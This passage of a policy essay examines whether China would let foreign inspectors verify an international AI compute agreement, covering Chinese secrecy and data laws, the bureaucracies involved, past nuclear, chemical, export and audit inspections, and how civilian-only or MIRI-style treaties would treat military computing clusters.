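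China's supercomputer rankings show how quickly gaps can discredit a list. A Chinese computing society publishes the country's top 100 machines, but the list released around the end of 2024 omitted several of the most powerful systems specialists believed China had. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) reports a consensus that the owners were avoiding further sanctions. That motive has nothing to do with evading an AI agreement, yet foreign specialists treated the whole list as opaque.

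Iraq also shows why other governments might insist on looking beyond the declared sites. Baker recounts that before 1991 it ran a secret nuclear programme in buildings next to facilities that international inspectors were visiting. A mixed computing centre would offer a similar opportunity to cheat, and a network cable could make it easier by joining the two halves.

### What Chinese law would mean for an operator

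The operator of a Chinese data centre could not agree to an inspection on its own authority. Under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature revised in 2024, state secrets can include scientific and economic matters as well as defence, and organisations must follow official procedures before giving them to foreigners. At the hypothetical centre, the naval institute's files would almost certainly be secret, and officials might also treat its contract or its share of the chips as secret. The operator would need their permission to hand over the customer records that inspectors most wanted.

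Under the Military Facilities Protection Law, revised in 2021, outsiders may not enter, photograph or measure a restricted military zone without approval from the relevant military authorities. A commercial data centre does not become such a zone just because the navy rents some of it. A cluster on a base would probably be in one, so the PLA would have legal control over inspectors' access.

Data might be harder to move than people. The Data Security Law of 2021 and its accompanying rules require a security assessment before companies export "important data", which regulators can interpret broadly. The law also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An international inspectorate may not count as such a body, but a cautious company would wait for a ruling before sending chip logs abroad. The Central Military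 Commission writes separate rules for military data.

Employees would also have reason to be cautious. Since 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data that bear on national security, even if they are unclassified. If inspectors asked an engineer about unusual jobs, the engineer would want written permission to answer.

All of these laws leave room for official approval, and the Data Security Law expressly refers to treaties that China has joined. If Beijing signed an agreement, it could authorise inspections or pass a law to carry them out. Chinese law is therefore a serious obstacle to a company that wants to open its centre voluntarily, but a much smaller one to a leadership that has decided to allow inspections. American operators would also need government permission before showing foreign inspectors classified work. The practical risk is delay, because if each visit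 needs several approvals, a suspect training run could be over before the inspectors get in. *How to Catch a GPU* treats verification as a technical question but concedes that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become the limiting factor before technical ones do.

### Who in Beijing would have to agree

China's foreign ministry would probably conduct at least part of any negotiation, but it could not secure access for inspectors by itself. Asia Society finds that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the bodies that run the country's AI system. The table lists the main ones. The last column is an inference from each body's responsibilities, since none has stated a position on inspections of this kind.

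| Body | Relevant responsibility | Likely worry |
|---|---|---|
| Central Military Commission and PLA | Military users and sites | Exposure of military work |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security | Spies among the inspectors |
| Ministry of Public Security | Network security in companies | Foreign instruments on Chinese networks |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Data security and rules for algorithms | Logs and model data leaving the country |
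| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Exposure of chip suppliers |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and computing infrastructure | Disclosure of national capacity |

The PLA reports through its own channel, so a civilian minister who favoured inspections could not order a naval institute to cooperate. The Central Military Commission has rapid-response groups in cities such as Chongqing and Shenzhen that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. If the leadership considered opening a commercial laboratory to inspectors, it might consult the same officers who had arranged for military work there.

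Senior party leaders would have to settle the disagreements. Asia Society identifies Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, as a possible key figure because he sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and technology policy. But only Xi heads both the party and the Central Military Commission, so access to a mixed site would probably require his approval, or at least a clear signal that he wanted it.

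This arrangement makes refusal the easier choice. The PLA and the security ministries would be harmed if an inspection exposed a secret, while the benefit of a safer AI race would not go to any of them in particular. Refusal is still not certain, contrary to the third premise. Xi could overrule them if he valued the agreement enough, and China has accepted foreign inspectors under other treaties.

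### Why better monitoring can increase the fear of spying

Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) that better instruments may not ease the trade-off. They could detect more while intruding less, but the same technology may also make espionage more effective. Daley applies this idea to an agreement that would require Washington and Beijing to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them.

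To apply Daley's argument to the hypothetical centre, suppose it reports only its total chip use each month. American analysts could use AI to combine these totals with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements, and might work out when the navy was running a major project. Beijing would then want to report less often, perhaps once a quarter. But quarterly totals would make it harder to rule out a hidden run, so Washington would ask for detailed logs. Better AI tools would help Washington find secrets as well as violations, so Beijing might resist more strongly as the tools improved. Since Washington could store the data, Beijing would also have to consider what future AI systems might extract from it.

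Domestic politics would add to the pressure. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept and did not come directly from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it cannot work. Governments would respond by demanding more access, which would make the other side more afraid of spying.

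The speed of this spiral depends on what the data reveals and how long it stays useful. A two-year-old record of chip use may reveal little about a laboratory's current methods, but the layout of a data centre may not change for a decade. Daley also assumes that both governments want some warning of each other's progress. A state that expected a lasting advantage from getting ahead would have reason to refuse even monitoring that leaked nothing.

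As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", which develops Vaynman's concept of demonstrable control over information. The monitoring system would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host could check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A device at the centre might report only that no run had crossed the threshold, and the operator could read that message before it left the building. Inspectors would also need assurance that the host had not altered the device or fed it false data. Daley says it is conjecture whether such a system could withstand a hostile state.

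By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coordinating body give the United States and China declarations, monitoring data and inspection results without filtering them. That would help each government check the other's compliance for itself, but the PLA would have to assume that American intelligence officers would read everything collected at a mixed site.

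Letting the host check outgoing data would address the fear that inspectors might leave with information about workloads or users' identities. It would do much less to address fears of targeting and sanctions, because a declaration is meant to supply the addresses and chip counts that create those risks.

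## What China has allowed foreign inspectors to see

Foreign inspectors have entered Chinese uranium and chemical plants, visited companies that buy American technology and read auditors' files on large Chinese companies. Since Beijing has accepted these inspections, the sceptic's third premise has to be that it refuses when inspectors might come across something the PLA wants to hide. Few of the sites that China has opened had military users, so its record is only a partial test of this narrower claim.

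### The nuclear sites on China's list

In September 1985 a Chinese delegate surprised the annual conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by offering to open some civilian nuclear plants to inspection. China was then the only one of the five acknowledged nuclear powers with no civilian facility under international inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The offer was voluntary, because China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992 and the treaty does not oblige these five states to accept the inspections it requires of its other members.

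The agreement that followed came into force in September 1989 and leaves most of the choices to China. Under the French text, *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (IAEA, 1989), China draws up a list of peaceful facilities and may add or remove facilities as it sees fit. The IAEA then chooses which listed facilities to put under safeguards, its term for checks that nuclear material has not gone missing. China can object to individual inspectors, but if repeated objections hold up inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board. If China considers a design particularly sensitive, inspectors have to study the documents in China and cannot insist on copies.

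China can also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards, but it must notify the agency. The article on withdrawals sets no limit on what China may do with the material afterwards. Inspectors can confirm that no uranium has left a selected plant unannounced, but they cannot tell what happens at plants that China never listed.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that China has submitted 30 facilities for safeguards, including power reactors, research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at only two, a power reactor and an enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's annual survey of nuclear disarmament (2026). The IAEA chooses the facilities, and the agreement requires it to spend no more than the purpose demands, so the gap is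 not evidence of Chinese obstruction. That year the IAEA applied safeguards at three facilities each in France and Britain, and one each in Russia and the United States.

The enrichment plant is a more important precedent than the reactor, because enrichment can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs. China may have had a commercial reason to open the plant to inspectors. The 1988 agreement lets safeguards in China count towards promises that Beijing has made under other agreements, which helps it buy foreign nuclear technology.

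The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in China. For 2024, it reported no sign that any of the five nuclear powers had withdrawn material from safeguards without declaring it.

In 2002 China became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring into force an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information. China's version omits complementary access, which lets inspectors go beyond the places they routinely check and would do more than any other provision to expose undeclared work. The American protocol includes it, and the French and British protocols include limited versions, as Hiroshima Prefecture notes.

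China has been more willing to host instruments that monitor from a distance. It has signed but not ratified the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that China has built ten of the eleven monitoring stations assigned to it, and names six that have passed international certification. These stations detect earth tremors, very low-pitched sound and radioactive particles. They can help reveal a nuclear explosion, including a Chinese one, without an inspector entering a weapons site.

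The government also arranges its own visits. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a nuclear facility in Chongqing where it had stopped construction at 85 percent. Showing an abandoned plant carries almost no risk for the government, and visitors learn little about the plants now in use.

### The missing plutonium reports

Nine countries, including China, agreed in the 1990s to tell the IAEA each year how much civilian plutonium they held. The scheme is voluntary, and the countries compile their own figures. China declared only 13.8 kilograms for the end of 2010 and 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* profile of China.

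China then stopped submitting its reports. By 2 March 2026 it had submitted none for 2017 to 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Britain and the United States were also late with their figures for 2023, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The United States never filed its 2023 report but did file the next one, whereas China has missed eight years of reports.

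By then, China's plans for fast reactors had made the figures more sensitive. Some neutrons from a fast reactor's core escape into a surrounding "blanket" of uranium, where uranium 238 absorbs them and turns into plutonium 239, the form most useful for weapons. If the operator removes the blanket early, little of the plutonium has time to turn into less useful forms. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the blanket and chemically separates the plutonium, which can be used in fuel for power stations or in warheads.

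China began building its first large fast reactor, the CFR-600, on an island in Fujian province in 2017, the first year for which it filed no plutonium report. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues estimate in *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* that one such reactor could make 130 to 165 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. In three or four months, it would make as much plutonium as China had declared by the end of 2016. The fissile materials panel estimates China's military stock at about 2.9 tonnes, so a year's output would add roughly 5 percent.

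Some evidence suggests that the project is not purely civilian. According to Albright and colleagues, the US Defense Department reported that China had described the reactors as a "national defense investment project" subject to the rules for military nuclear facilities. China says the first reactor is strictly civilian, and Russia supplied equipment and fuel under an agreement that requires its peaceful use. The agreement does not mention the second reactor, which is under construction at the same site.

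Reprocessing also has a military past. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Vice Premier Li Peng announced a plan in 1987 to end military reprocessing at a site called Plant 404 and build a civilian plant. The facility types in the foreign ministry's safeguards list include neither fast reactors nor reprocessing plants, though the list may be incomplete.

Even an accurate annual plutonium report would be revealing. Suppose the reactor produced 150 kilograms in a year, a reprocessing plant separated all of it, and China's declared civilian stock rose by only 20 kilograms. Foreign analysts would ask where the other 130 had gone. They could do the same subtraction with declared training runs at the hypothetical computing centre, where the remainder was the navy's share. A government can keep such a remainder secret only by falsifying its report or ceasing to file it.

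Nobody has shown that China has put plutonium from these reactors into weapons, and Beijing has not publicly explained why it stopped the reports. "It is entirely possible that this breeder program is purely civilian," Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst at the UN's disarmament research institute, told The Japan Times (2023), but he added that the end of the reports was one thing that made him nervous. The timing could be a coincidence, but if the programme is innocent, China could easily have calmed such fears by continuing to report.

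Meanwhile, *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China* (Shen, 2026) called in May for stronger oversight of Japan, citing an imbalance between the sensitive nuclear material Japan produces and what it uses. Japan declared 44.4 tonnes of plutonium for the end of 2024, most of it stored in Britain and France. New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* calls the Chinese position hypocritical. Stricter inspections for Japan are justified because it has renounced nuclear weapons by treaty and China has not, but this difference does not explain why China abandoned a promise it had kept for years.

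China's foreign ministry says nuclear transparency should be voluntary and depend on each state's circumstances. On that view, China was free to stop its declarations. It could likewise declare its AI clusters voluntarily while the figures were harmless, then stop when they began to reveal a large military project.

### Chemical plants, including military ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives China much less control over where inspectors go. China ratified it in 1997, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Each member must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities and many other plants that produce organic chemicals, whether privately or publicly owned. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses which of them to inspect, partly at random. For most ordinary commercial plants, it gives five days' notice and stays for about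 a day. Operators can protect trade secrets through managed access.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers military facilities. If a PLA laboratory made more than 100 grams a year of a nerve agent to test gas masks, China would have to declare it and admit inspectors. When China joined the convention, it declared former chemical weapons production facilities, and the OPCW verified that they were destroyed or converted. These are probably the clearest cases of China opening former weapons sites to international inspectors, though production had ended. The OPCW has also designated two PLA-linked laboratories in Beijing to analyse samples for it, so some Chinese military scientists work with the inspectorate as well as being subject to its inspections.

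For the two broadest classes of commercial plant, the convention limits a country to three inspections a year plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites, and China's chemical industry is far larger than that. China has received several hundred inspections of all kinds since 1997, which is a long record of routine cooperation, but coverage is thin. If a country had 1,000 plants and received 20 inspections a year, each plant would be inspected once every 50 years on average.

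The American complaints concern work that routine visits are unlikely to cover. US compliance reports in the early 2000s alleged that China had kept the ability to restart chemical weapons production. More recently, the State Department has declined to certify that China is meeting its obligations, citing research, some of it at military institutes, on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. China denies having a chemical weapons programme. The allegations rest partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine, and research on toxins can have medical or defensive uses.

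Washington could test its suspicions by requesting a challenge inspection, but no member of the convention has ever done so. In 1993, before China joined the convention, the United States said a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran and demanded an inspection. After a standoff lasting weeks, China let Saudi officials search the ship in a Saudi port with American experts present. They found none of the chemicals, but Washington refused to apologise. The incident gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust inspections based on American intelligence, though it is also a precedent for allowing one.

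China gained a good deal from joining the convention. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out would have hurt Chinese exporters. The convention also obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War, and OPCW inspectors monitor that work. The convention's inspections are easier to defend at home than a demand aimed at China alone, because every other member accepts the same ones.

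### Visits to buyers of American technology

End-use checks are the nearest precedent for counting AI chips in China, because American officials have sought to check exported computers there since the 1990s. When the US Commerce Department licenses the sale of a controlled product, it may ask to visit the buyer and confirm that the product is where it should be and is being used as the buyer promised. The department chooses which buyers to check, but in China its officers need China's commerce ministry to arrange the visit, and Chinese officials go with them. The visit concerns the American product, so the buyer can keep unrelated work out of view.

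In 1997 the United States learned that a Sun Microsystems computer sold for civilian use had reached a military research institute in Changsha, the kind of diversion that inspectors of a mixed civilian and military site would worry about. China returned the machine after American protests. In 1998 the two governments agreed on visits to buyers of powerful computers, but a committee of the US House of Representatives complained in 1999 that Beijing treated the requests as non-binding. China also wanted its own ministry to carry out the checks, with American officials present only by invitation.

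A further understanding in 2004 made visits more regular but did not end the delays. By 2022, some requests had been waiting a long time, partly because of China's pandemic restrictions. Delay was useful to Beijing because it avoided an open refusal and carried little penalty. It also made the checks less informative, because buyers had months to move anything they wanted to hide.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced penalties for companies whose checks were delayed. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would begin moving the company to its Unverified List, which makes American suppliers more cautious and removes some exemptions from licensing. After another 60 days without a check, it would start adding the company to the stricter Entity List, where it later put Zhipu. The department added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that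 day.

Chinese companies already knew that a listing could hurt their market value. WuXi Biologics, a drug manufacturer, had lost more than a fifth of its value in one morning in February 2022 after Washington put two of its units on the Unverified List. Once the new rule was in force, China's commerce ministry began to arrange visits more quickly. By mid-December American officials had completed enough checks to remove about two dozen Chinese companies from the list, and they removed another 27 in August 2023.

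The speed of the change suggests that the earlier delays were a political choice, since neither Chinese secrecy law nor the technology had changed in those ten weeks. But the easing of pandemic rules may have helped, and the PLA had little reason to object to these visits. Washington seldom knowingly licenses advanced technology for Chinese military users, so the sites it asks to visit are mostly civilian. A shell company that buys smuggled chips for a naval institute never applies for a licence, so it would not be on the list of visits.

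The checks are also one-sided, since Chinese officials do not make similar visits to American factories to check on Chinese exports. Beijing tolerated this because its companies wanted the American goods. If China could make equally good chips at home, the threat to withhold American ones would be much less effective.

### The audit papers

Since 2002, American law has required regulators to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For years China would not let the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect the auditors of Chinese companies freely. It argued that audit papers might contain state secrets and that foreign officials had no right to enforce their rules on Chinese soil. When American regulators in 2011 demanded papers on a software company suspected of fraud, Deloitte's Chinese affiliate replied that handing them over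 could expose its partners to prison.

In December 2020 Congress increased the pressure on China to change this position. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, a company would lose access to American stock markets if regulators could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. More than 200 Chinese companies were at risk. On 26 August 2022 the audit board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry.

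The American side got most of what it had asked for. The board could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, see complete papers with nothing blacked out, and interview staff. Chinese regulators would assist and could attend interviews. Inspectors could read some sensitive material, such as personal data, but not take it away. China described the agreement as reciprocal, with each side able to inspect relevant audit firms in the other's jurisdiction, though the pressure for it had come from Washington.

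More than 30 American staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The following spring, the board reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which is some evidence that China did not limit inspectors to the firms' best work.

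Chinese companies held state secrets in 2022 just as they had in 2020, but Beijing had found that it could keep most of them out of the audit papers, or take the companies that worried it off American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited commercial reasons such as cost, but leaving also put their future audits beyond the inspectors' reach. In early 2023 Chinese regulators revised a confidentiality rule that had required Chinese officials to lead any such inspection.

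Some of what remained could still involve military work. Reuters reported that Alibaba, now on the Pentagon's list, was among the first companies whose audits the Americans selected. An audit file may contain major contracts and customer names, so it could reveal a large military client. But it would not show what that client was computing, and auditors have no reason to collect model weights or job logs.

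### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who chose what to inspect | What China gained | Same duties for others | Military users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | China made the list, the IAEA picked from it | Standing and nuclear trade | Partly, since the other nuclear powers have their own offers | Not evident at the two sites in 2024 |
| Plutonium reports | China reported its own figures | Some trust abroad | Yes, for nine countries | Possible at the fast reactors |
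| Chemical inspections | The OPCW, from compulsory declarations | Chemical trade and Japan's clean-up | Yes, for all members | Past weapons sites, and any declared military laboratories |
| End-use checks | Washington, among buyers of American goods | Continued supplies | No | Rare among licensed buyers |
| Audit inspections | The American audit board | Access to American investors | On paper | None on site, though papers may name military clients |

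China kept the right to choose which sites foreigners inspected when it had the least to lose by refusing them that choice. Nobody could punish it for offering only a short list of nuclear plants for inspection, and nobody has punished it for ending its plutonium reports. Foreigners chose the sites when China wanted access to a market or a supply of technology that the other side could credibly cut off.

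Reciprocity seems to have mattered less to China than what it stood to gain or lose. China accepted one-sided end-use checks but abandoned a plutonium scheme in which eight other countries took part. Equal treatment probably still helped persuade China to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention, the only one of the five arrangements that gives inspectors a general right to enter military sites.

Each of these inspections also had a narrow purpose, which was to find out whether uranium was missing, a factory was making a listed chemical, a machine was in its place or an auditor had done its job. Asking a computing centre to account for all of its work would be a much broader inquiry.

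### Bad faith or a high enough price

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants AI agreements because it intends to cheat. They write that courts would make American companies comply, while Communist Party members would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Their evidence comes from China's conduct under trade agreements and from German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. They do not discuss any of the five inspection arrangements above, a serious gap in an argument about whether inspecting China can work.

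Parts of the record support those who doubt that inspections in China would work. China stopped its plutonium reports when they were about to become useful, and American doubts about its chemical research centre on places that routine inspectors may never visit. A country can cooperate fully at declared sites and cheat elsewhere, so several hundred uneventful chemical inspections cannot rule out cheating. The inspections are evidence against the stronger claim that Beijing would refuse access or make it worthless whatever the terms.

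A better explanation of the five cases is that China accepts inspection when the scope is fixed and refusing would have serious consequences. This accounts for the sudden changes in 2022, which a settled policy of bad faith does not, and for the halt in plutonium reporting, which brought Beijing only some suspicion. But the explanation was fitted to a handful of cases after the fact. None of them involved a foreign demand to enter a building where the PLA was doing current, secret work, so nobody knows whether any penalty would have made China let inspectors in.

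Washington would also find it harder to pressure China into allowing inspections of AI facilities. In 2022, it threatened Chinese companies with the loss of stock market listings or supplies of goods they still had. It already denies them most advanced chips, so it would have to offer relief from controls and sanctions. Congress might block that relief, and a later president could withdraw it. Alibaba and Tencent want to come off American lists badly enough to lobby for it, but the PLA would gain nothing directly if they succeeded.

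Beijing would probably find it easier to have the naval institute move its racks out of the hypothetical computing centre before the first inspection than to refuse inspectors entry. The state-owned companies did something similar when they delisted from New York before the auditors arrived. The commercial laboratory could then admit inspectors without exposing the navy's work, and the dispute would shift to the building where the racks had gone.

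## Whether an agreement limited to civilian training would avoid the problem

If the naval institute moved its racks into a building of its own, negotiators could agree to exempt that building from inspection. A civilian-only regime would exempt every military site. China would declare the clusters that companies use for frontier training and let inspectors visit them, but it would not have to declare the PLA's own computers. If such an agreement still controlled the training that matters, the sceptic's fourth premise would be false.

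Much depends on how negotiators define "civilian". They could define it by who owns the computers or by the declared purpose of the work. They could also apply the rules to any training run above the threshold, whoever conducts it and for whatever purpose.

### Three ways to define "civilian"

If the agreement defined civilian training by who owns the cluster, its rules would apply to every cluster that does not belong to the armed forces or a defence organisation. Some Chinese bodies would be hard to classify, such as the PLA supplier China Electronics Technology Group and the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory.

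The owner-based definition also gives Beijing little protection at the sites that worry it most. A civilian company runs the hypothetical computing centre, so inspectors could enter and find the navy's racks. The navy could keep them out by buying its 4,000 chips and the room that houses them, and the agreement would then no longer cover those chips, even though they had not moved.

A purpose-based definition instead exempts any training run that its sponsor declares military, wherever it takes place. This protects the PLA best but is also the easiest to abuse, because an official can change a run's status by changing a form. Foreign inspectors could check the declaration only by finding out what the model was for, which is the secret the exemption is supposed to protect.

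The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower purpose test. It exempts systems that companies put on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A similar test in an AI agreement would cover a general-purpose model like Qwen even if the PLA also used it, but would still exempt a separate training run for the PLA alone.

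An activity-based definition would exempt most military computing. PLA units could simulate weapons or adapt open-weight models without telling anyone, but a PLA institute that trained a frontier model would have to report the run. Any military cluster big enough for such a run would also have to be on the list, so the regime would not be strictly civilian-only.

| Class of site | Owner-based | Purpose-based | Activity-based |
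|---|---|---|---|
| Military-run | Escapes | Escapes | Inside the rules if it is big enough for a run above the threshold |
| Mixed | Inside the rules, unless the military buys its share of the chips | The military share escapes | Inside the rules if it is big enough, military share included |
| Civilian with remote military customers | Inside the rules | Each military job escapes | Inside the rules if it is big enough, though small military jobs need no report |
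| Civilian with no military customers | Inside the rules | Inside the rules until someone declares a run military | Inside the rules if it is big enough |

The activity-based definition leaves the fewest gaps, and it may require less of the PLA than the table suggests. Even the largest military cluster in the public purchasing records, at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), is too small to fall under the simple agreement described earlier, so there would be no need to decide whether it was military.

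Mixed sites would still be a problem. The navy's 4,000 chips could not reach the threshold in a year on their own, but they share a building with 16,000 others. Inspectors would want to confirm that nobody had combined the two groups for one large training run.

### What nuclear safeguards leave out

Civilian nuclear inspections use a purpose-based definition. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based on the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. The agreements apply to nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on a state's territory or under its control anywhere. Inspectors verify that nobody diverts this material to nuclear weapons.

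The definition works fairly well because these states have given up nuclear weapons. If inspectors find a secret enrichment plant, the state cannot excuse it by calling it military. China has made no such promise, and its own agreement lets it choose which plants to list. An AI agreement that exempted military training would put every country in China's position, since each could carry out restricted training by calling it military.

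States without nuclear weapons may still use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes, chiefly submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the common text lets a state take material out of safeguards for such purposes once it has made an arrangement with the agency. The state must report the amount and composition of this material but need not reveal classified details of the military activity. Safeguards apply again when the material returns to peaceful use.

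Negotiators could write a similar clause for chips. China might withdraw 5,000 of them from inspection for the navy to use, report the number and type, and return them when the navy had finished. Other governments would know how many chips were exempt but not what the navy did with them.

Nobody knows how well such a clause works in practice, because by May 2025 no state had concluded an arrangement under paragraph 14, according to the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025). Australia has asked to negotiate one as part of AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States, because it plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The communication summarizes a workshop on the subject that China hosted in Vienna. Participants disagreed about what counts as a permitted military activity. They asked who has the authority to interpret the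 clause, who would decide which details were classified, and how anyone could verify a submarine's fuel at sea.

Some participants objected that the agency had changed its glossary in 2022. The old wording required its board to approve an arrangement in advance, but the new wording requires only a report to the board. The disagreement goes back to the drafting of the common text, when the agency's director general first proposed a clause requiring the board's approval, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, or VCDNP (2023). The submarines were still on the board's agenda in September 2026, when Britain replied to criticism on behalf of the three partners (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026).

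Chinese diplomats have therefore spent years pointing out the dangers of a vague military exemption, and American negotiators could quote them if Beijing asked for one in an AI agreement. Both governments would then have to reverse the positions they took on the nuclear exemption, which Washington wants to work for Australia.

### The line between civilian and military AI at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue on how to govern it. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confines both to "the non-military domain". A June draft excluded military AI from the scope of the resolution, and the final text also expressly excludes it from the activities of the panel and the dialogue.

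A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI and excludes civilian AI, the reverse of the August resolution's scope. The August resolution does not define "non-military", however, and many frontier models would be hard to classify. For example, a company might train a model for office work and sell it to an army a month later.

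These mandates are weak evidence that governments would accept a civilian-only inspection regime. The panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "non-prescriptive", and the dialogue lasts up to two days. Neither body can inspect anything, so governments gave up very little by agreeing to the mandates. They do suggest that a civilian limit would be familiar to diplomats and easy to propose.

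*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found similar military exemptions in national laws across its sample of twenty middle powers. The study excluded defence rules because governments often do not publish them, and an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Foreign governments would face the same uncertainty about an exempt PLA cluster, where the PLA might train its models under strict safety rules or under none.

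### Certifying countries instead of clusters

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed plan for a civilian agreement. It counts all AI as civilian except systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A model that a company trained on its own initiative would remain civilian even if the PLA bought it afterwards. A model trained under a secret PLA contract would be harder to classify, because the company could use its own chips and engineers, and it could be disputed whether the work was under the state's "direct authority".

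Under the plan, a new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify whole countries. Each country's own regulator would license and check its laboratories, and the organisation would audit the regulator. Other countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from an uncertified country and refuse to sell it AI chips. A country might have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate.

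Trager and colleagues borrow much of this from civil aviation. A UN agency audits how each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If American regulators find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can stop its airlines from flying to the United States, so governments have a strong commercial reason to comply.

Beijing might find this plan easier to accept than foreign inspections, because Chinese officials would enter the hypothetical centre while foreign auditors looked at the regulator's rules, staff and records. The penalty also fits China's past behaviour. When Chinese companies were about to lose access to American investors, China let American officials choose which audit files to inspect.

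Washington would get much weaker assurance in return, because it would have to rely on a Chinese regulator that answers to the same leadership as the PLA. A crash may eventually expose a careless aviation regulator, but a secret training run may leave no public trace until somebody uses the model. The organisation could monitor companies directly for governments that asked, but Beijing would be unlikely to do so.

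### A draft treaty with no military exemption

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, takes the opposite approach in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans until researchers know how to control it. Each country would promise not to conduct training runs above 10^24 FLOP or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The ban would apply to armies as well as companies. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the work before it began.

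Countries would also have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. They would submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers and update it every 90 days. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 would have been exactly at the limit, but NUDT's 474 linked servers would be far above it.

MIRI's researchers make some allowance for military secrecy. At sites sensitive for national security, foreign inspectors might have less physical access and rely more on automated checks. The researchers acknowledge that armed forces may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which have nothing to do with AI. They would still require confirmation that nobody was using those centres for dangerous AI work. If the inspectorate could not get enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner would have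 to switch them off.

They also admit that lighter checks at some sites could damage the agreement if countries thought the checks were unfair. China might suspect the Pentagon of calling ordinary data centres sensitive, and the United States might suspect the PLA of the same thing.

The number of military sites an agreement involves depends heavily on its compute threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, the known PLA clusters are too small to matter. Under MIRI's lower limits, inspectors would have to deal with modest server rooms on bases in both countries. MIRI wants low limits partly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, but such limits cover far more of the sites that generals want to keep closed. MIRI's researchers accept that governments are not yet worried enough to agree to this.

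### The case for leaving the military out

A civilian-only agreement would not require the PLA to admit foreign officials to its own sites, which is the demand it has most reason to refuse. The Pentagon would have the same reason to welcome the limit. Civilian ministries in Beijing would still have to persuade the security services, but they would not need the military's permission to show inspectors a company's cluster, provided the PLA had already stopped using it.

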